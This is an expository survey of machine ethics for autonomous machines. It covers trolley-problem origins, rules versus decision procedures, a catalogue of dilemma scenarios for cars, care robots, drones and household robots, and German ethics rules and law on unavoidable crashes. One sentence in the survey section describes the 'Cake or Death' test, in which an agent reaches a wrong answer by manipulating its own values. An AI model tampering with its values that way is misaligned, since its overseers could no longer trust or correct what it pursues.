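# Moral rules and decision procedures for autonomous machines in dilemmas

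## What a moral dilemma is, and what a machine's designer has to decide

An autonomous machine is a physical system, such as a car, a robot or a drone, that selects and carries out actions without a human choosing each one. It will face some situations in which moral requirements conflict. Keeping a pedestrian safe can put a passenger in danger, and relieving a patient's pain can mean disobeying an instruction. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the machine will do in such situations. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and engineers have worked on how to decide this for about two decades, mostly under the name of machine ethics. They share many examples but lack a common vocabulary, and they use the word "dilemma" in several different senses.

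### Conflict, dilemma and unavoidable harm

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes a self-driving car on a busy street. A boy runs into the road after his ball. Braking alone will not save him. To miss him, the car must swerve into a parked car.

Suppose a machine can avoid hitting a boy only by crashing into an empty parked car. It ought not to hit the boy and ought not to wreck a stranger's property, but it cannot avoid doing both. This is a moral conflict, but it is easy to resolve because the boy's life matters more than the car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives an early example from Plato, in which a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. The duty to protect people from harm overrides the duty to return the weapon.

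Scheutz then puts a person in the parked car. Whichever way the machine steers, it will probably kill somebody. This is an unavoidable-harm case, one in which every available action injures or kills someone.

It may or may not also be a moral dilemma in the strict sense, in which the agent ought to do each of two things, can do either, cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The hardest examples are symmetrical. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp guard tells a mother to pick which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. The same requirement, to save her child, applies to each of them, and a requirement cannot override itself. Some philosophers conclude that Sophie does wrong whatever she does. Others reply that her real duty is disjunctive, to save one or the other, and that she does no wrong if she manages that. This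 reply may clear Sophie, but it is of limited use to an engineer, who still has to decide which way the vehicle should turn.

Many cases of unavoidable harm are not strict dilemmas. In *Moral Dilemmas*, a chapter on the psychology of such choices, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane point out that most philosophers think it right to divert a runaway train from five workmen onto one. Those philosophers therefore believe that a right option exists. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane also describe a middle category, in which a person knows what to do but it is still fitting to feel torn, as when a soldier must leave injured civilians behind to protect his unit. Lawyers and engineers seldom make these distinctions. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, uses "moral dilemma" for any situation in which all the options bring comparable harm, and Scheutz says he uses the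 term non-technically.

The strict sense of "dilemma" still matters to a designer for a logical reason. If O(A) means "the agent ought to do A", a strict dilemma is a case where O(A) and O(B) are both true but the agent cannot do both. Most people accept two principles, first that "ought" implies "can", and second that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The second principle gives O(A and B), and the first then implies that the agent can do both, which contradicts the description of the case. So a philosopher who believes in strict dilemmas has to give up one of the principles, and much of the modern debate is about which one.

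The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which agents can obey all of them in every circumstance. A rulebook can meet that standard and still fail on an actual street, by requiring incompatible actions or giving no answer. People can live with rules that fail in this way, but an engineer faces a more practical problem, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will do something even when its rules don't settle what it should do.

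A moral rule, such as "do not hit pedestrians", is a general statement of what must, may or must not be done in circumstances of a given kind. A decision procedure, by contrast, takes a described situation and a set of options and returns the option to carry out. The rule about pedestrians is a good one, but it doesn't determine which path to take when every path hits a pedestrian. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that prescriptions are enough for people, but "for machines we need algorithms", and that an algorithm has to specify in advance the situations it will handle.

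### What the trolley cases were for

Nearly all the scenarios in this field descend from a few pages of moral philosophy written for a different purpose. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. She compared him with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and will kill them unless he produces a culprit. The judge can satisfy them only by framing and executing an innocent man. In both cases, one death would save five people. Foot wanted to know why we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while the judge's act appals most of us.

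The usual answer at the time was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect where it would be forbidden as an end or a means. Foot preferred to distinguish negative duties, not to injure people, from positive duties, to bring them aid. The negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver has two negative duties in conflict, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would have to injure one man in order to aid five. On her account, doctors may also withhold a scarce drug from one patient who needs the whole dose and divide it among five who need a fifth each, because both duties are to give aid, but they may not kill a man to make a serum from his body.

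Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle in 1976 and identified a problem with Foot's solution. According to the course notes *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), her paper of that year describes Frank, a passenger on a trolley whose driver has just died of shock. If Frank does nothing, he arguably kills nobody and only lets five people die. Turning the trolley would therefore breach a negative duty for the sake of a positive one, which Foot forbids the judge to do, yet it seems that Frank may turn it. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) made the same argument with a bystander at a switch, and compared him with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. The problem is to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate.

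Thomson's own answer was that the bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, by means that do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights, whereas the surgeon creates a new threat. Someone who shoves a fat man off a footbridge to stop the trolley also redirects an existing threat, but shoving the man itself infringes his rights. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption. Lillehammer records in *The Trolley Problem* that she eventually rejected the verdict the exemption was meant to explain, that the bystander may turn the trolley.

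All of this work used verdicts about the cases as data. Thomson reported that everyone she asked said the driver may turn and the surgeon may not operate, and the problem was to find a principle that fits both answers. Much of the later work on machines instead used trolley-like cases to find out what the answer is. The most famous example is the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to going further and scoring an algorithm's ethics by how often it agrees with such survey answers. He argues that the score measures only agreement with the people surveyed, which seems right. He also claims that moral dilemmas have no correct answer by design, but this goes too far for Foot's and Thomson's texts, since both accepted that the driver may turn.

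Foot's principle does not establish that the designer of a self-driving car should simply aim for the least injury. The car does resemble her tram driver more than Thomson's bystander, because it runs into someone whichever way it goes. But Thomson also imagined a surgeon whose five patients are dying because he carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If they die, he will have killed five people, yet he still may not kill a sixth person for the organs. Killing five may well be worse than killing one, but this alone does not settle what an agent is permitted to do.

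### Judging a driver and programming a car

German criminal lawyers told very similar stories, some of them earlier, and used them to ask about criminal guilt. In 1915 Josef Kohler described a motorist who can no longer stop but can still steer, with people ahead of him, to his left and to his right, none of whom can get away. He asked whether the law can punish the motorist, and answered "certainly not". In 1951 Hans Welzel described a freight car that has broken loose on a mountain line and is racing towards a standing passenger train. A railway official switches it onto the only siding, where, as he expected, it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official is not culpable. Kirchmair, who translates both passages, draws attention to these conclusions.

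These questions are asked ex post, after the event, about one person who had to act in an emergency, whereas a designer chooses ex ante, before anything has happened. The answers do not settle the designer's choice, because finding that someone should go unpunished for an act is not the same as recommending it. The Ethics Commission set up by Germany's transport minister accepted this distinction in its 2017 report. It wrote that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably, and that such judgements are made in retrospect and rest on special circumstances, so they do not readily turn into general instructions for a program.

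A driver has only a fraction of a second to react, and nobody expects him to have a theory. The designer has months to decide and colleagues to argue with, and the decision will apply to every vehicle of the model. Kirchmair notes that a coincidence one motorist could ignore for a lifetime becomes likely to happen somewhere once there are millions of cars. Rarity is therefore a weaker reason for leaving the case open than it first appears.

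Foot's workmen are already standing on their tracks, but when a designer fixes a rule, nobody knows who the victims will be. The Commission saw that this might change the moral position. If a program lowers the risk to every road user equally, then at the time the rule was fixed it was in the interest even of those it later sacrifices. The argument is serious, but it depends on the risk being lowered equally. A program that protected passengers first would not meet that condition, least of all for people who never ride in such cars. The Commission backed away from the argument in the same report, refusing to offset one human life against another. Kirchmair writes that its members could not agree on a consistent explanation.

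### Theories, and ways of building them in

Three families of moral theory supply most of the candidate rules. Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes; utilitarianism, the best-known version, adds up everyone's welfare. Deontology holds that some duties and rights bind us even when breaking them would produce a better outcome. Contractualism, which owes its current form mainly to T. M. Scanlon, judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and considers each person's complaint separately instead of adding the complaints together. The Commission's point about unidentified victims resembles contractualism because it depends on what each road user would have reason to accept beforehand.

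Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, describes a care-home case in which two of these families give different answers. A resident with severe cognitive impairment physically resists essential treatment and endangers himself and the people near him. A consequentialist would have the robot sedate him at once to limit the harm, even though this would compromise his dignity. A deontologist would hesitate to override his autonomy but accept that someone has to intervene. A contractualist might ask whether the residents could reasonably reject a standing policy of sedation if each imagined being the person restrained as well as the person in danger.

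A designer who has chosen an ethical theory must still decide how much of it to build into the machine. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in Philosophy Now, summarises the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent reacts automatically to given situations in ways its designers built in as precautions. An explicit agent has general principles and interprets them to fit various kinds of situations. Implicit agents work well in the cases their designers foresaw. Scheutz illustrates their limits with a robot vacuum cleaner that has no safety features for cats. It starts up with a cat sitting on it, and the cat leaps off and sprains its ankle.

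A second distinction concerns where the moral content comes from. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) sorted the methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In a top-down design, engineers write an algorithm around a chosen theory or set of rules. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns to tell right from wrong from examples or feedback, without being given a theory. A hybrid starts with rules or values and modifies them through learning. Yaacov summarizes the standard complaints that top-down systems are rigid in new situations, and that bottom-up systems cannot give a transparent justification and may absorb the biases of the people they learn from.

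### Where a rule can enter

An autonomous machine works in a loop. It senses its surroundings, predicts how they will change, plans by comparing possible actions, and acts. LaCroix gives the example of a car approaching a crossing. The system must detect that something is there, recognise it as a pedestrian, predict whether the pedestrian will step out, and slow down or stop.

A moral rule can enter at any of these stages, and people often overlook the early ones. A rule that protects pedestrians works only if the software can recognize pedestrians. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the street. According to LaCroix, its software had apparently switched between labelling her a vehicle, a person and another object, and it made no allowance for jaywalkers. At the prediction stage, a designer decides how probable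 a collision must be before it counts. At the planning stage, the machine can weigh harm against delay or energy use, or a rule can exclude forbidden actions before the machine chooses among the rest.

Scheutz works through the filter step by step. Begin with an instruction of the form "in situation S, do A". Add a list of impermissible actions, and block A if it is on the list. The robot may now simply stand still, which can be wrong too, so put "do nothing" on the list as well. Next define the permissible set

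PermAct(S) = {A : A is applicable in S and A is not on the forbidden list}

and have the robot take the best member of it. In an unavoidable-harm case this set can be empty. The procedure then returns nothing and the robot stands still, which the list forbids. Falling back on whichever action has the highest utility does not help much if utility measures the wrong things: a robot might leave a badly wounded person lying there and call for help because carrying him would use too much energy.

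Scheutz concludes that simple rules and utility calculations are both bound to fail in such cases, and that robots need something closer to human moral reasoning. His argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a filter also needs a ranking. Charisi and colleagues describe such a design, in which the software follows a ranked list of principles, with "do no harm" above "do not damage property", for example, and selects the least unethical action available. If the parked car is empty, this list gives the right answer immediately.

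One weakness of fixed rankings is that most pairs of duties have no constant order, as W. D. Ross observed in 1930. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not when the harm is slight and the promise important. In Scheutz's other main example, an elder-care robot has orders to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication, but the connection is down and its patient is in excruciating pain that a harmless dose would relieve. A robot that ranks obedience first would leave her in pain, but one that ranks relief first would also be allowed to skip the call when the dose was dangerous. Another weakness is that a ranking can produce a tie. If there is a person in the parked car, both options break the same top-ranked rule, so the designer has to add something else, such as an estimate of how likely each path is to kill, or a default of staying in lane.

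## The scenarios researchers have studied

Depending on the machine's situation, a ranking of duties may end in a tie, and standing still may not be a safe fallback. Researchers have tried out their rules on fairly few cases. The table describes the main ones, using the same features for each.

| Case | Who can be harmed | Options | What is certain | Time | Duties in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
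| Brake failure | Pedestrians, sometimes passengers | Stay on course or swerve | Who dies on each path | A second or two | Not killing one group, not killing the other |
| Tunnel | One child, one passenger | Hit the child or the wall | One of them dies | A second or two | Protecting the passenger, protecting the child |
| Two motorcyclists | A rider with a helmet, a rider without | Hit either one | A collision, but not the injuries | A second or two | Least harm, fairness to the careful rider |
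| Oncoming car | Occupants of several cars, a pedestrian | Stay in lane, or swerve to either side | A collision, but not how bad | A second or two | Protecting the occupant, sparing people who had no part in it |
| Slow cyclist | Cyclist, oncoming traffic | Wait, pass in lane, or use the opposite lane | Very little; the risks are small | Seconds to minutes | Safety margin, traffic law, the passenger's time |
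| Refused medicine | Patient | Accept, persuade, or report | The refusal, but not the harm | Hours | Respecting a choice, preventing harm |
| Monitoring at home | Resident | Watch always, sometimes, or on request | The loss of privacy, but not a fall | Months | Privacy, safety |
| Rescue and triage | Victims who need help at once | Larger group first, best chances first, or draw lots | Perhaps the numbers | Minutes | Saving the most, giving each an equal chance |
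| Armed drone | Civilians, soldiers | Fire, wait, or hold fire | Often not even who the target is | Seconds to hours | Military aims, protection of civilians |
| Scarce organs | Patients on a waiting list | Any suitable recipient | That some will go without | Hours to days | Benefit, urgency, fairness |
| Burning room | The robot, its owner's property | Fetch an object or stay out | The fire, but not what the object is worth | Minutes | Serving the owner, preserving the robot |
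| Ladybird on the floor | An insect | Stop or keep cleaning | Very little until the sensors identify it | Seconds, but the robot can stop | Sparing animals, doing the job |

### Crashes and ordinary driving

The brake-failure case is the best known, because the Moral Machine survey is based on it. A self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for a crossing, and a picture shows who will die if it stays on course and who will die if it swerves. The survey varies nine attributes of the choice, such as the number and age of the victims. *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of moral problems for software agents, lists a simpler version in which the car kills either its passenger or five pedestrians.

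In the philosopher Jason Millar's tunnel case, a car carrying one person is about to enter a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or steer into the rock and kill its passenger. One person dies either way, so a rule to save the most lives doesn't favor either choice. Millar used the case to ask who should decide, and doubted that engineers should do so on the passenger's behalf.

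The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. If its software minimises expected injury, it will hit the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. He then suffers for having been careful, and if riders learn of the policy, some may stop wearing helmets. Aiming at the rider without a helmet avoids this, but in effect it punishes a minor fault with severe injury. The case is more useful than most because it sets minimising harm against fairness without relying on different numbers of victims or on certain death. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) extends the worry to whole classes of road user, whom a crash policy could "punish" for choosing a safer mode of transport.

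Robinson and colleagues also describe a crash in which fault matters, unlike one where the brakes simply fail. A human driver swerves into the lane of an autonomous car, which brakes but cannot stop in time. The autonomous car can stay in its lane and take a head-on collision, for which the other driver is responsible. It can swerve across the road and risk hitting another oncoming car, or turn towards the pavement and risk hitting a pedestrian. Staying in lane may be the worst option for the car's own occupant, who also did nothing wrong.

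Few experiments offer more than two options. An exception is *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which participants chose whether to program a car with one passenger to "swerve", "stay" or "random". The experimenters added "random" to avoid forcing a two-way choice. Two-way cases remain common in engineering work. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) tests a learned driving policy on 200 human-annotated collision scenarios, and its introduction treats every junction where a collision is imminent as some form of trolley problem. This stretches the term considerably, since a car at a junction can usually brake and can seldom predict who will die.

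Ordinary driving also involves moral choices, though with much lower stakes. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) uses clips of an automated car that stays behind a cyclist, overtakes within its own lane, or overtakes using the opposite lane. Staying behind delays the passenger, overtaking within the lane leaves the cyclist less room, and using the opposite lane can put the car in the way of oncoming traffic. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Lin himself argued that braking, following distance and passing cyclists are moral choices about how much risk each road user bears. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) similarly argues that such choices together determine public safety and how fair people think the cars are. A car sets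 its following distance on every trip, so even a small bias in it would affect a great many people.

### Care robots

A care robot usually has more time to decide than a self-driving car, and it can often pass the problem to a human. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. MedEthEx, a program that derived its rules from training cases in medical ethics, advised the nurse to try again to change his mind. It gave his refusal less weight because he might not foresee the consequences, in which case his decision would not be fully autonomous. A patient who understood the consequences and still refused would be a harder test. MedEthEx only gave advice, and its developers never tested it with users in a hospital.

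A related system, EthEl, tracks whether elderly patients take their medicine. As Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a human overseer enters when a dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours that harm takes to reach its maximum. Unlike in any crash case, the conflict therefore changes with time, and respecting a patient's refusal may be right at noon but wrong by evening.

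Other care cases involve duties besides preventing harm. Nallur reports a dilemma in which a health-care robot could get its patient to exercise by lying to him or making him feel guilty. Another project involved patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Its robot intervened when, for instance, the patient started yelling, so the carer's interests counted as well as the patient's.

Privacy and safety obviously conflict for any machine that watches over people at home. A camera in the bathroom would show at once that a resident had fallen, but it would also film him every time he used the room. Nallur compares ten implemented systems, and none of them deals with this conflict.

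### Rescue, triage and scarce organs

In one scenario, a rescue robot can reach either a room with five people or a room with one. If it counts lives, it goes to the five. *Criticizing Ethics According* (2024) contrasts this with the deontological view that everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue, so the number of lives is not decisive. A robot that tossed a coin would give each of the six people a one-in-two chance, and would leave the five to die half the time. Nallur's triage example adds the victims' prospects. A system must decide whether to prioritize a wounded adult with a good chance of recovery or children, whatever their condition.

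Robots have to choose whom to help first more often than they have to decide who lives. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) contains nine cases about whom to help first, which combine three contrasts from the Moral Machine with three settings (care, education and public services). In one case, a robot can give dementia therapy to three residents or to one. The settings come from reviews that together cover 8,016 studies of social robots, so the robots' jobs are realistic. The choices are less realistic because every case forces the robot to pick one side and guarantees harm to the other, whereas a real care home could schedule the fourth resident's therapy for the afternoon.

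Three related projects used a simpler rescue scenario, in which one robot had to stop a second robot, representing a human, from falling into a hole.

This literature constantly discusses organs, nearly always through Thomson's surgeon case. *CORDA* (2026), a set of 90 written dilemmas for testing language models, uses the surgeon as its example of a medical case and an overcrowded lifeboat as its example of a resource case. The surgeon case asks whether one may kill to obtain organs. A transplant service already has the organs and must choose among patients who differ in urgency, expected benefit and time spent waiting, which is closer to Foot's scarce drug case. Software helps match donors with patients in some countries, but implemented systems in machine ethics hardly address this allocation problem. Allocation also fits the field awkwardly, because a program that ranks patients is not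 a physical machine, and doctors can review the ranking before anyone operates.

### Weapons and aircraft

Unlike a car with failed brakes, an armed robot can usually hold fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used this option in his "ethical governor", which suppresses lethal actions that would break the laws of war or the army's rules of engagement. Holding fire can still have morally bad results, since soldiers or civilians may die in an attack that the robot could have stopped, but it gives the designer a default that isn't available in the tunnel case.

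The hard part is describing the situation. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish military from civilian targets and to keep the harm in proportion to the military gain. Nallur judges that no known governor could make the inferences needed to assess proportionality, and notes that no experiments showed how robots using Arkin's architecture fared in difficult situations. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a later military model that weighs harm to civilians, military necessity, proportionality and the prospect of success. Its developers adjusted the weights on a scenario and compared the results with the judgments of experts and laypeople.

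Civilian drones present a less dramatic version of the problem when the rules of the air conflict. In these cases, a system called ETHAN picks the plan that least violates four ranked principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property.

### Household robots and a vacuum cleaner for ladybirds

In the Burning Room dilemma, a robot must decide whether to risk itself for an object its owner values. The choice would be easy if the robot had data on how much the owner values the object compared with the robot, but it lacks this information and has no time to get it. The difficulty comes from a missing fact about the owner, so this is hardly a moral dilemma even in the loose sense. It may still be closer to domestic life than the trolley problem is.

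*RobotValues* (2026) uses a language model to generate large numbers of domestic cases. Each prompt includes details of a household, the residents' health and work, the room and the time of day. It requires a case in which an ordinary task, such as cooking, fetching things or safety monitoring, reaches a point where "reasonable observers could disagree". This method produces many small conflicts that philosophers would not have thought to write down. It cannot show how often robots will encounter such conflicts, because every prompt requires one.

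The smallest case in the field, and perhaps the most completely specified, is the robot vacuum cleaner in Bendel's *LADYBIRD* (2017), which is designed to spare ladybirds. Its decision tree starts with cleaning, then checks whether something is in the way, whether it is an animal, and how large it is. The tree treats a cat as no problem because it is too big to be sucked in, though Scheutz's example of a cat with a sprained ankle suggests that the tree needs another branch. To identify a ladybird, the robot combines a colour sensor, a check on the pattern of spots and recognition of the whole animal, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. If it detects a ladybird, it stops and can tell its owner. The design makes an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies because some people deliberately vacuum them up, and Bendel concedes that this exception contradicts the design's purpose.

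Bendel concludes from this design that in a home the owner's own morality may be enough, although critics often say that moral machines would need a universal ethics, which nobody has. Buyers who don't care about beetles can choose another model. This argument is convincing for beetles but does not carry over to cars, because the pedestrian in front of the car had no say in which model its owner bought. Bendel accepts that sorting and counting people raises problems that sorting animals does not.

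### What the surveys counted

Tolmeijer and colleagues made the most careful count of implemented systems. They searched eight databases, followed up related work, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. Almost three in four of the papers have no specific field of use. They classify the rest as medical (six), military (two), cars (two), home care (two) and engineering ethics (one).

Few of the systems that had been built or specified in detail by 2020 dealt with cars, and many more dealt with medicine. This is surprising because cars dominate the debate. LaCroix lists nearly forty works from 2009 to 2021 that cite Foot's paper in connection with autonomous vehicles, as well as others that discuss trolley problems without citing her.

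Only about a quarter of the systems used a real or simulated robot. In roughly three out of four, a person had to prepare the input by hand, for instance by encoding the case in logic. These systems never had to find out the facts themselves, which helps explain why the facts are certain in so many scenarios. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples.

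Nallur's review discusses selected work, so it shows what developers use as tests but cannot give proportions for the whole field. The four common dilemmas he names are the trolley problem, which is the most popular, the Burning Room, the lying robot, and "Cake or Death". In "Cake or Death", an agent unsure whether it should bake a cake or kill someone can reach the obviously wrong answer by manipulating its own values. Of the ten systems he compares, five had been evaluated in simulation and three in studies with users. Nallur accepts that the dilemmas may be too narrow and may reflect technologists' biases, but he expects engineers to keep using them until somebody offers another objective test.

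Systems that learn by trial and error have a different stock of cases. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, started from 605 search results and kept 62 papers by one statement in their review and 48 by another. They sort the examples as follows, with one paper appearing twice:

| Type of example | Papers |
|---|---|
| Moving around while goals or values conflict | 10 |
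| Sharing resources fairly | 7 |
| Abstract worlds with forbidden or preferred states | 6 |
| Detailed simulations (power grids, financial markets) | 2 |
| Other | 10 |

Few of these examples involve deaths. In two papers, an agent learns to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts, and in four papers by a single team, an agent plays a game in which it should put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at others. Vishwanath and colleagues found that only the resource-sharing examples had become common across the literature, and that few settings were used by more than one team. They also doubt that some examples, such as a robot chef that learns what its owner likes to eat, are about ethics at all.

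Newer reviews broaden the coverage but don't provide a comparable count of scenarios. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) groups systems by the source of their moral guidance. Its examples of field-specific rules include two works each on medicine, war and road traffic, one on aviation and three on social norms. It concentrates on single machines and does not aim to be exhaustive. *Moral decision-making in AI* (2025) analyses 280 articles, but on AI systems of every kind. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) has since updated the survey of implementations.

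The cases mostly involve a single machine, a choice between two actions, and the duty not to injure or kill people. Built systems most often deal with medicine, and thought experiments with car crashes. Researchers have seriously studied how to divide things fairly mainly in learning experiments. A few cases concern honesty. Animals appear in Bendel's designs, in ETHAN's ranking and in 15 of the 90 dilemmas in CORDA. Almost no cases deal with privacy or the allocation of organs.

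## Rules set by ethics commissions and by law

Governments, too, have concentrated on cars, and Germany acted first. A former constitutional judge chaired its transport minister's Ethics Commission, whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by the transport ministry (BMVI, its German initials), contains twenty rules. Rules 5, 7, 8 and 9 deal with harm that a car may be unable to prevent.

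### Four rules on harm

Rule 5 requires makers to design cars so that critical situations, including dilemmas, do not arise. Makers can do this through ordinary engineering, by keeping cars to roads they can handle, fitting better sensors and brakes, warning people at risk and programming the cars to drive defensively. This rule is the least debated and probably prevents the most deaths. But the Commission accepted that some accidents would still happen while automated cars shared the road with everyone else, so it needed further rules.

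Under rule 7, human life comes first when harm is unavoidable, and a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. It must therefore hit the empty parked car rather than the boy. The commission's members recognized that this ranking can fail, since damaging property could make a road tanker spill its oil or a city's power grid collapse. They kept it because engineers could build it with existing technology and it offered the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases.

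Rule 8 concerns decisions in genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The Commission held that these decisions depend on the situation and on the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so nobody can standardise them or program them in an ethically unquestionable way. In one of its examples, a driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and must either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. If he is steering, he decides for himself whether to accept his own death, but if a programmer has already decided, he is subject to somebody else's choice, even if that choice is correct.

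Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Commission, discusses a similar case in *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by his university, TUM. He says that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should simply brake as hard as it can. But braking in lane is also a programmed response, and it puts the remaining risk on the child. Since a car cannot leave the decision open, rule 8 works better as advice about which default to choose than as a reason not to choose one.

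Under Rule 9, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition, although many members of the public would spare the young. The rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

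This last part is hard to reconcile with another of the Commission's principles, that nobody may oblige a car's user to give his life for others. In the tunnel case, hitting the child seems to sacrifice someone uninvolved, while steering into the rock forces the passenger to sacrifice himself. Lütge advises braking without saying which principle takes priority, but in practice this favours the passenger.

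### Where the members disagreed about numbers

The Commission's discussion of the number of victims starts from a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on a law about hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this reduces them to mere instruments. The members wrote that lawmakers should respect the ruling, but argued that cars might be different because a programmer does not know who the victims will be. They compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk of infection for everyone.

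The commission members refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, but they added an exception. If several lives are "already imminently threatened" and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible, it seems reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest people. According to BMVI's report, the members reached no consensus on this and recommended further study.

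How much the exception allows depends on who counts as already threatened. If a car is heading for three people and can turn slightly so that it hits only one of them, it threatens nobody new. If turning would instead hit someone standing on the pavement, it endangers a person who was not previously threatened. Kirchmair reads the exception broadly, as covering a car that turns away from three people and hits one or two others. That reading leaves very little of the ban on offsetting victims in place.

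Lütge describes a firmer conclusion than the report does. He says the members debated numbers at length and concluded that one can justify reducing the number of casualties. He adds that the severity of injuries also matters, so a car should not kill one person to avoid grazing several.

### What became law

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow cars without drivers. The federal government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), contained the provision on dilemmas, section 1e(2) no. 2, which Kirchmair quotes from the Act in nearly the same words. It requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

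- (a) Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If it cannot avoid harming one or another of several different legal interests, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- (c) If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

Condition (b) comes from rule 7 and condition (c) from the first part of rule 9. The legislature left out both the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the suggestion that reducing their number may be justifiable.

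Rule 5 had more influence on the Act than these three conditions suggest. A driverless car may operate only in an area that the authorities have approved. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic law, it must put itself into a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and wait for a human "technical supervisor" to approve it. It must also refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. The Act therefore lets a human decide slow conflicts, such as whether to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, but it cannot do this when a collision is two seconds away.

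A decree of June 2022 added a rule for cases where a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's. The car must not give the protection of other road users or uninvolved third parties lower priority than that of its occupants. It may treat everyone equally, and the wording does not forbid putting the others first. Kirchmair reports that the provision became known as the "Mercedes rule". A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their own occupants first.

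### One person or three

Suppose an empty car can no longer stop. Three people are in its lane and one is on the pavement, and it will kill whoever it hits. The Mercedes rule does not apply because there are no occupants. Condition (b) produces a tie because human lives are at risk on both sides. Condition (c) does not help either, because group size is not a personal characteristic.

Condition (a) seems to favour hitting the one person, but only if "harm" is added up across victims, which the Act does not specify. The decree requires a car to avoid collisions by emergency braking, or by swerving where this endangers nobody. It therefore does not require a swerve onto the pavement, but it does not forbid one either. Two makers could program opposite responses and both claim to comply.

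Real software would also be working with probabilities. In von Ungern-Sternberg (2020), in *Tod durch Algorithmus*, a car that turns onto the pavement has an 85% chance of injuring the pedestrian there and a 55% chance of killing him. The example leaves open the risk to each of the three people in the lane. If each of them has a 20% chance of being killed, the expected number of deaths is

stay in lane: 3 × 0.20 = 0.60

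turn onto the pavement: 1 × 0.55 = 0.55

"Reducing harm" could describe either of two programs that would act differently in this case. A program that minimises expected deaths would turn, while one that follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, would stay in lane, where nobody's risk is above 20%. They would make the same choice only if the risk to each of the three were below about 18% or above 55%.

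### Should the law count people?

Kirchmair thinks the law must settle how cars act in these dilemmas, mainly because a state that says nothing is not neutral. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect life. If a state orders cars to hit the smaller group, it is responsible for those deaths. If it forbids this, it lets more people die. If it says nothing, companies decide. Each option interferes with somebody's right to life and so needs a justification. Programming cars never to swerve, or to choose at random, would also lead to more deaths over time.

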